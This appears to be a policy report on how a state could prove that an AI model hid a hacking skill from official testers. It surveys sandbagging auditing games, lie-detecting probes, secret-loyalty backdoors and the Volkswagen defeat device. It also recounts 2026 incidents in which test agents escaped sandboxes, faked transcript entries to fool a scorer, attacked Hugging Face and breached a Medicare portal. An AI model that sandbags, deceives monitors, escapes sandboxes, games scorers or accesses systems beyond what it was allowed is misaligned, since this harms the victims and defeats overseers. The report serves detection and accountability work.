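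She would be a much weaker witness on why the model failed the official test. She might have seen low scores, or the model's written reasoning about holding back, and she could describe both accurately. But she can't observe the cause directly, and her colleagues may be equally uncertain. If she says that the model "knew it was being tested", State A should ask whether an experiment showed this or whether it is her interpretation. Otherwise it may repeat the Lockheed lawyers' mistake of presenting a surmise as knowledge.

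Under the rules of US federal courts, a model's confession resembles a reading from an instrument more than testimony. A witness must swear or affirm to tell the truth, an ordinary witness may testify only about matters within personal knowledge, and the hearsay rules define a statement as something a person asserts. Whoever relies on a model's confession should therefore have to show that the model's reports are reliable. In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary proposed a similar rule, which would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

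A model on sale usually has no record of its session with the official testers, so its answer about that session may be only a plausible guess. State A could also rephrase the question hundreds of times until it got a confession. A denial is also weak evidence, since honest and deceptive models would both be expected to deny the charge. Apollo Research reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that after OpenAI's o1 had acted deceptively, it maintained the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

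Training might make confessions more useful. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model to add a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and rewarded that report only for honesty. On tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in about 4% of cases. That is encouraging, but the researchers could check each confession against what the model had done, whereas State A can't see what happened in the official test. A confession would help State A most if it included a checkable detail, such as the clue the model used to recognise the test.

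### Where an AI employee can report

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because those protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawmakers have since filled part of this gap.

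California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also prohibits materially false statements about such risks, so an employee could report a developer for lying about a model's hacking ability if that ability posed a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

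SB 53's protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who ran the tests, or a sales engineer who saw the model break into a customer's network, would have to rely on other laws. Under SB 53, protected employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not to State A. State A also couldn't get the reports through California's public-records law, because SB 53 exempts them.

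The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send evidence anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive follow-up questions through an encrypted channel. Legal protection against retaliation comes separately, from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which was due to start covering breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It protects reports to the employer, national authorities and EU bodies, and in some circumstances to the public, but not reports to governments outside the EU. An engineer in California could use the tool, but might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

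The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would extend protection across the United States. It would cover contractors and former employees, and would protect reports of dangers to public safety even when no one has broken a law. It does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't enact it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The bill would protect reports only to domestic recipients, namely regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employer. It would also protect employees who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology, so an engineer who gave technical files to State A could be creating a danger that the bill encourages people to report.

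She could also be committing a crime. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an American official to report a suspected offence, but it doesn't protect disclosure to foreign officials in the same way. Taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government is economic espionage, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The safer route is to report to the attorney general or the AI Office and hope that they inform State A, though neither has a general duty to do so. If the developer had deceived State B's own government, it would have a reason to investigate. If State B already knew of the hidden skill and preferred to keep it secret, reporting through domestic channels might achieve nothing. None of the three measures offers the financial rewards that seemed to lead more health care employees to come forward.

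### Defectors and the problem of checking them

States have faced this problem in arms control, where an insider may have to flee before speaking. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a biological research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, was developing plague and other diseases as weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, but the treaty gave other members no right to inspect.

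Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's account to press Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts denied any offensive work and restricted what they could see. The visit alone could not establish whether Pasechnik was right, but evidence supporting him emerged in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed, and Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States and described it in greater detail.

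The Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball" also claimed first-hand technical knowledge. From 2000, he told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on his reports but didn't let American officers question him, so US analysts were judging summaries of what he had said. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the US case for mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on him. American intelligence had already identified one of the few other sources as a fabricator. In 2011 Curveball admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

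Judging by their credentials, both men were likely to know. But British officers could question Pasechnik at length, and a second senior insider later confirmed the core of his account. If State A receives an engineer's story through another government, it should ask to interview her directly and check whether apparently separate sources are repeating one another.

US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Three days later, inspectors already in Iraq searched the site where Curveball said the laboratories had operated and found nothing to support his story. The invasion began less than six weeks after the search, and American intelligence agencies did not formally withdraw his reports until May 2004.

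## What behaviour reveals and what internal access adds

A whistleblower can tell State A where to look, but many accusers won't have one and must start from the model's behaviour. Researchers have tested how much auditors can learn from behaviour by building models that hide something and asking auditors to find it. Some auditors have only black-box access, while others can also read the model's activations, search its training data or train it further.

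Because the researchers built the models, they know which ones are deceptive and can count the auditors' mistakes. But a model they made deceptive on purpose may behave differently from one that became deceptive by accident during training.

### A game with five models

The experiment closest to State A's allegation is an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests than they could. The other team, the auditors, received the models and their test scores and had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

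Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar held back on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest, but the first team had given Baobab and Maple odd habits to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The auditors could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was honest.

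In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, small classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both deceptive models and at 50% or less for all three honest ones. They also had to support each accusation with evidence a referee found clear.

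| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Auditors' estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to release. They had probably exaggerated their estimates because they needed extreme ones to win, but that doesn't explain why they trusted Cedar and suspected all three honest models.

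Yew was a copy of the weaker model that the auditors already knew to be honest, padded with layers that only made it look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, so they wrongly became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated tool made a similar error with Baobab, treating a score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible attempt to look neither too weak nor too strong. State A could make the same mistake if it assumed that any advanced model must be good at hacking and read a low score as concealment.

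The auditors relied most on prompting in the first phase. They reran the tests with different instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Many prompts helped the honest models as much as the deceptive ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The auditors correctly suspected Oak of hiding hacking skill after a new prompt raised its score by 8 percentage points, but they never found a principled way to tell that kind of gain from a harmless one. State A's main evidence is also a better result under different conditions, so it has the same problem.

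Training the models worked better. Where they had time, the auditors trained the suspect model many times on one correct solution from a stronger model. One example teaches a model little, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the skill. Cedar improved sharply on test after test, and the auditors reversed their view of it. They ran out of time before they could train Yew at all or try the method on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points and probably exposed the model.

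Even this method had trouble separating deceptive models from honest ones. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test after training on one example, so the auditors wrongly continued to suspect it. Training could also exaggerate how much a model was hiding, since Oak had been hiding only about 13 points of hacking performance. A large gain is good evidence that the model can now do the task, but weaker evidence that it was hiding the ability before.

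Black-box methods did much better in an earlier trial game, in which the first team made little effort to fool the auditors. In 40 hours of work, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three honest ones. The honest models had no distracting habits, and some of the deceptive answers contained obviously intentional mistakes.

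It is hard to know which game better represents a real case. The final game resembles one where a developer deliberately cheats its testers, because the first team trained the deception in directly. A model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it might write about its plan and be easier to catch, or it might adapt to the investigation and be harder to catch. The two games involved ten models in total and one team of auditors, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

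### Looking for inconsistent answers

The auditors in the game mostly judged whether a transcript looked suspicious. Statistical tests might be more reliable if deceptive models produce patterns that honest models rarely do.

One test for feigned ignorance comes from forensic psychology. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test with four options per question should still get about a quarter right by guessing, so a person who gets almost none right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The test missed them because they tended to choose answers in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct one. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options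 and again found a preference for certain positions. An auditor could look for that preference, but a more capable model could avoid both it and a below-chance score by answering only some questions wrongly and spreading its errors evenly.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a more general method from educational testing. It estimates how difficult each question is from the answers of many models, then asks whether one model's successes and failures fit together. The probability that a model passes a question is

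P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose that a is 2 and a model has an ability of 1. It has a 98% chance of passing an easy question with a difficulty of −1, and a 12% chance of passing a hard one with a difficulty of 2. The chance that it fails the easy question and passes the hard one is only about 0.2%. One such pair could be an accident, but an honest model should produce few of them.

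The researchers tried the method on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They told some models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, and set the cutoff so that the method would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious about only one category of harm, and 97% of those in which a particular phrase triggered the caution. When a model was extra cautious about everything, the rate fell to 35%, because its answers looked like those of a more careful ordinary model.

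A comparison with the model's earlier scores filled most of that gap. It caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution, and the two methods together caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds. These are the best black-box results for any form of sandbagging discussed here, but there are several reasons not to apply them directly to State A's case:

- The models were exaggerating their caution on a test of refusals. A model that conceals a hacking skill might leave different traces.
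- They were following a simple instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.
- The comparison needs an honest earlier score. If the model has hidden its skill from the official testers since its first evaluation, its old scores will be as misleading as the new ones.
- The 10% false-alarm rate applies only to the test of answer patterns. An auditor who flags a model when either method raises suspicion will accuse at least as many honest models, and probably more.

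The same study is of more immediate use to State A for a simpler question, whether the version on sale is the one the testers examined. The researchers stored models' answers to 500 questions and compared them with new answers from 16 online services. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. If the official testers kept their transcripts, State A could ask them to run a similar check. A match would make it less likely that the model had undergone a major update, but it would show only that the two versions behave alike. A small update could improve the model's hacking and leave most of its other answers unchanged.

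The underlying difficulty, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that investigators measure sandbagging against a capability they may not know. The paper's experiment addresses this by asking a model the same questions twice, once in plain form and once as part of a test for dangerous capabilities. A question counts as sandbagged only if the model got it right in the plain version and wrong in the test, and a second AI model that reads the full transcript, including the reasoning, judges the error deliberate.

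State A could run the first half of that experiment with ordinary paid access. It could give the model the same network to attack, with the same tools and time, and change only the signs that this is an official test. If the model succeeds in one setting and repeatedly fails in the other, poor tools or too little time can't explain the difference. The explanation might still be innocent. For example, the test's wording might confuse the model or make it overcautious. State A would want to read the model's reasoning to find out, but the developer may not disclose it.

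### Searching without knowing what to look for

An accuser who suspects only that a model is hiding something has a much harder job than State A, which at least knows which skill to test.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a secret loyalty to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for instance through political violence. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it, and in no more than 1 in 40 similar conversations without the trigger.

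The researchers gave auditors five levels of knowledge, from a general warning that models can have hidden objectives to the name of the politician and the trigger. They tried five black-box techniques based on prepared prompts, such as asking directly or supplying the opening words of the model's reply, and collected 30 answers per technique from each model. No answer revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, even when they knew the trigger. Once they had the name, the most successful combination of technique and model revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers.

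The 17% is the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, 5 out of 30, not a share of models. One clear, repeatable answer might be enough to justify a closer look. When the researchers checked by hand, they found no such answers from the original models, which lacked the loyalty. An insider could supply the politician's name, which might therefore make an apparently hopeless search practical. The name helped less with three other models, whose training data contained a smaller share of planted examples. With the name, at most 3% of their answers revealed the loyalty, or one in 30.

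An accuser who knows exactly what to look for can lead an honest model into producing it. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool that holds longer conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. When Petri had both the name and the trigger, the three main models with the loyalty displayed it in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no secret loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. Lockheed's witnesses similarly said things under questioning that they didn't know to be true.

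The researchers had more success with the training data. They asked an AI monitor to rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen conversations from each data set were, then checked whether the highest-rated ones were the planted examples. The monitor found planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it was less precise than with larger shares. At 3%, a random sample of 100 would contain about three planted conversations, so this finding is based on very few cases. A real developer's data could be far larger, with a much smaller share of planted examples. The approach still has an advantage over questioning the model, because it doesn't require guessing which conversation will trigger the loyalty.

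*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the main evidence that outsiders can do better without seeing a model's internals. It introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it usually wouldn't admit to. Some flatter every user, some are sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws, and some quietly prefer Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

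The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool had another AI model write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text instead of replying in a conversation. The best white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the models that were easiest to investigate, access to activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the hardest ones the agent did slightly worse with this access than with ordinary chat.

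The agent's success rate fell to 22.3% when it used a white-box tool that altered the model's activations to push the model towards honesty. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. An inspector with full access to the weights could therefore extract false confessions too.

These results differ from those for secret loyalty partly because of how often the behaviour appears. A model that flatters everyone shows this in its first reply. The agent also found the models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 ordinary chat runs. For one group of models that oppose AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16 ordinary runs. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics raised this to 8, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

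The 58% figure is less encouraging for an accuser than it looks. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the study couldn't measure how often the agent would accuse an honest model. The agent's best tools also require a model that will continue raw text, or control over the start of its reply, and an ordinary chat window offers neither. None of the 14 behaviours was sandbagging, in which a model hides a skill by failing on purpose. Sandbagging is harder for users to notice than flattery, because they see only the failure.

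### Reading the model's activations

Researchers train a probe on examples in which they know whether a model was lying, then use it to score new answers. Much of the work on probes reports the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

One widely used probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the original code set the cutoff. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

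A probe that works on one kind of deception may also fail on another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. When the researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. For sandbagging, the standard probe scored 0.518, which is close to guessing, and even the best choice reached only 0.657. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set were almost perfect for nine of the ten sets. An inspector who already had labelled examples of a model's deception could therefore probably build a good probe, but would have little need for it.

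Cooney and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether the test models are lying at all. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to repeat it without any belief about the sky's colour. The researchers examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Some earlier tests may therefore have penalised probes for missing lies that didn't exist.

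They responded by building 13 models that mentioned the hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Two probes had scored 0.85 and 0.81 on models that lied because of an instruction, but scored only 0.52 and 0.65 on the new models. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, helped by the researchers having selected for reasoning that revealed the belief. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful alongside other evidence.

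The strongest case for white-box access comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which trained larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts. In one experiment, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that a reader of the transcripts could not tell the two apart. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If that result holds up elsewhere, probes on activations can sometimes detect lies that are undetectable from transcripts alone.

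Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was above 0.9 for five of the eight, a clear improvement on the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their best probe. The larger training set and more complex probes may explain much of the improvement. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the clearer examples, which were lies that an AI judge could recognise from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the judge had cleared. An inspector would also have to deal with the unclear ones.

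The probe was weakest, with an AUC of only 0.63, on the model most relevant to State A, which deliberately did badly at mathematics in English and denied it when asked. The researchers suspect that the model didn't always believe it had this goal, so its denial may not have been a lie. After they showed it an example of its own behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible. If it is right, an inspector could face a model that underperforms on a test because of its training but has no accessible belief that it is doing so, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

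Inspectors would also have to question the model in the right setting. The eighth model secretly steered corporate customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. With the cutoff set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to corporate customers, but only 2% of its denials when a free user asked the same question. State A's inspectors could therefore miss the deception if they questioned the model as free users.

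Some of this evidence may be available without white-box access. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with a much simpler measure, the model's probability of admitting the lie relative to its probability of denying it. Across the eight models, the simpler measure had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. It uses only the model's output probabilities, which a developer could disclose while keeping the weights and activations private.

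These findings don't necessarily conflict with the poor results for white-box tools in *AuditBench*. The agent there had to work out what the hidden behaviour was, and a long list of activation features often left it with too many leads to follow. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe was only used to detect whether a particular denial was false, and an accuser with a specific allegation has a task closer to that one. However, the sandbagging game supports the more cautious view for State A's particular allegation. Probes gave Cedar consistently high deception scores, but the auditors didn't trust the scores enough to use them. The probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives, and they didn't work on Oak, the model that was hiding its hacking skill.

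### Which evidence supports which claim

State A would gain most from training access if it needed to show that the model had the hacking skill. In the sandbagging game, prompting was unreliable, while training on one correct solution brought out the full performance of both deceptive models. Inspectors could supply the correct solution and watch the developer's staff run the training, without taking the weights away. They would need a saved copy of the version that the official testers examined, because a result from a later version wouldn't show what the earlier one could do. They should also train some comparable honest models in the same way to learn how much improvement is normal.

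The logs are probably a better place than the activations to start looking for why the model failed the official test. If the model's written reasoning from that session includes a decision to fail the test, inspectors have specific evidence that others can check. But the reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, and a model that can sandbag without writing about it will leave no such evidence in the logs. Inspectors would then have to rely on probes, which have performed worst on sandbagging. Even with full access, they might be unable to tell whether the model deceived anyone.

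None of these experiments examined what a company's staff knew, so the claim against the developer still depends mainly on its training records and internal messages. Training examples that rewarded failure on hacking tests would be strong evidence of where the behaviour came from. Inspectors would still need to learn who added the examples, since an outside attacker can also plant data in a training set.

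An access threshold based only on behaviour would have worked badly in the sandbagging game. A rule that opened a developer's records whenever the auditors were at least 90% sure after the first phase would have exposed four developers, three of them honest, and left Cedar's records closed. Raising the threshold to 95% would not have helped, because only Yew would have qualified, and it was honest. Five models are too few to establish how often this would happen, but they show that a higher threshold doesn't protect honest developers if the accuser's confidence comes from misleading evidence.

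Honest models are most at risk if they are weaker than people expect, have strange habits or improve a great deal with better instructions. State A could reduce the risk by asking for less certainty about deception and a more careful comparison. A repeated gap on identical tasks would be better grounds for access than a suspicious-looking transcript, provided there is also a check that the version hasn't changed and similar tests on honest models.

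Such a rule would still miss models that behave consistently, including some of the most deceptive ones. An accuser's tests may never set off a secret loyalty that has a rare trigger. If the model had hidden its skill from State A's engineers as well as from the official testers, State A would have had no difference in performance to report.

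## Three cases in which outsiders had only external traces

Outsiders first suspected Volkswagen because its diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, a gap similar to the one State A has seen in the model's hacking. In two incidents in 2026, outsiders had less evidence. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, could tell that AI agents (models that use tools and act on their own) had attacked it, but not whose agents they were. The Australian government didn't know that an agent had broken into one of its health websites until the developer reported it.

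### Volkswagen, 2014 to 2015

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove the cars over California routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove the Passat between Los Angeles and Seattle.

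Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW generally stayed within the limit, except on a hilly rural route. Yet both Volkswagens passed the official driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator.

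These figures had several possible innocent explanations. Real roads have steeper hills and harder acceleration than the laboratory cycle, which is a fixed sequence of speeds. The engineers had tested only one car of each model, so either Volkswagen might have had a faulty part. Volkswagen could also have designed its exhaust system badly without meaning to cheat. Road conditions were a less convincing explanation because the BMW had coped with most of them.

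According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued on 18 September 2015, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming its cars' excess emissions on various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a recall to fix them. The California regulator then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road. It found that the repair had helped only a little and that none of the company's explanations accounted for the results. The two agencies made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it could explain the emissions. The company admitted only then that it had installed a "defeat device", software that recognised an official test and turned up the emission controls until the test ended.

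The notice listed some of the clues that the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Contag, Li and colleagues later examined the code itself in *How They Did It* (2017). The code in Volkswagen's cars compared the distance travelled over time with the profiles of official driving tests. The researchers checked about 900 versions of engine software, mostly from the Volkswagen group, and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. Every owner had a copy of the decisive evidence in their car, whereas an AI developer's customers usually don't receive the model's weights.

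Nobody could tell from the code who had ordered it. That emerged from the criminal investigation and the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it agreed to plead guilty in January 2017. Supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and attract enough buyers, so they had engineers write the software. A later update, which Volkswagen described to regulators and customers as an improvement, also made the cars better at recognising a test. Around the time of the admission, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents.

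### Hugging Face, July and August 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its production systems the previous weekend. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which came from many short-lived computer environments. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish. The company didn't know which model had powered the agents, but suggested that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards.

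Both suggestions involved an outsider misusing a model, but in fact a developer had lost control of its own test. Hugging Face, the victim, first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI's tools were among those whose safeguards blocked it, and that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

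OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face attack while investigating a different problem. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July.

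The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

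OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to review the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

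The reviewers spent only six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and almost everything they read came from 7 to 13 July. How OpenAI had trained the model and handled the incident was outside their remit. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though the reviewers said they had noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They admitted that some of their decisions about the text were influenced by the possibility that a critical report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

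#### What the logs showed about motive

The transcripts changed the account of what the agents were trying to do. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, according to which the entire attack was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The reviewers thought that most agents were instead looking for information about the program that scored the test, so that they could trick it.

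The reviewers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The reviewers had no time to check these labels and said that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI, with far more data, still described the agents as trying to find or steal answers. Hugging Face's inference was therefore reasonable, but it probably missed the motive closest to deception. An agent that studies the scorer may be planning to fool somebody, which an agent doesn't need to do to steal an answer.

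#### Whether the reviewers found deception

The reviewers found many attempts to deceive an automated scorer. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such false entries. All the false entries the reviewers noticed were small, obvious trials, and the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer they expected. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the transcripts.

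There was much less evidence that the agents tried to deceive people. METR reported that they "only very rarely and weakly" reasoned about avoiding detection by humans. The clearest examples involved people at Hugging Face. One agent proposed malicious changes to the company's code and described them as temporary diagnostics. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gave the same assessment for Redwood, and OpenAI also reported little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. None of the three accounts establishes that the agents deceived OpenAI's staff.

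They don't rule it out either. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read most of them. METR said it might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis. The model's first summary of the false diagnostics didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The reviewers saw no sign that this was deliberate, but the error favoured a model under investigation.

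The evidence on what OpenAI's staff knew comes mainly from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the attack, they had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments. In May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken full control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and added new restrictions, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. The company says the leaders of its incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages. These facts are good evidence of carelessness, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were attacking Hugging Face and hid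 it.

### The Medicare portal, June to October 2026

The Australian government had no trace of its own to interpret. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found that it could use the public search page to send instructions to the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

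The records came to light because OpenAI started searching billions of past training and test runs for behaviour similar to the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips from the public. Staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Those details come from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November at a senator's request.

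Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. In the first official account, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

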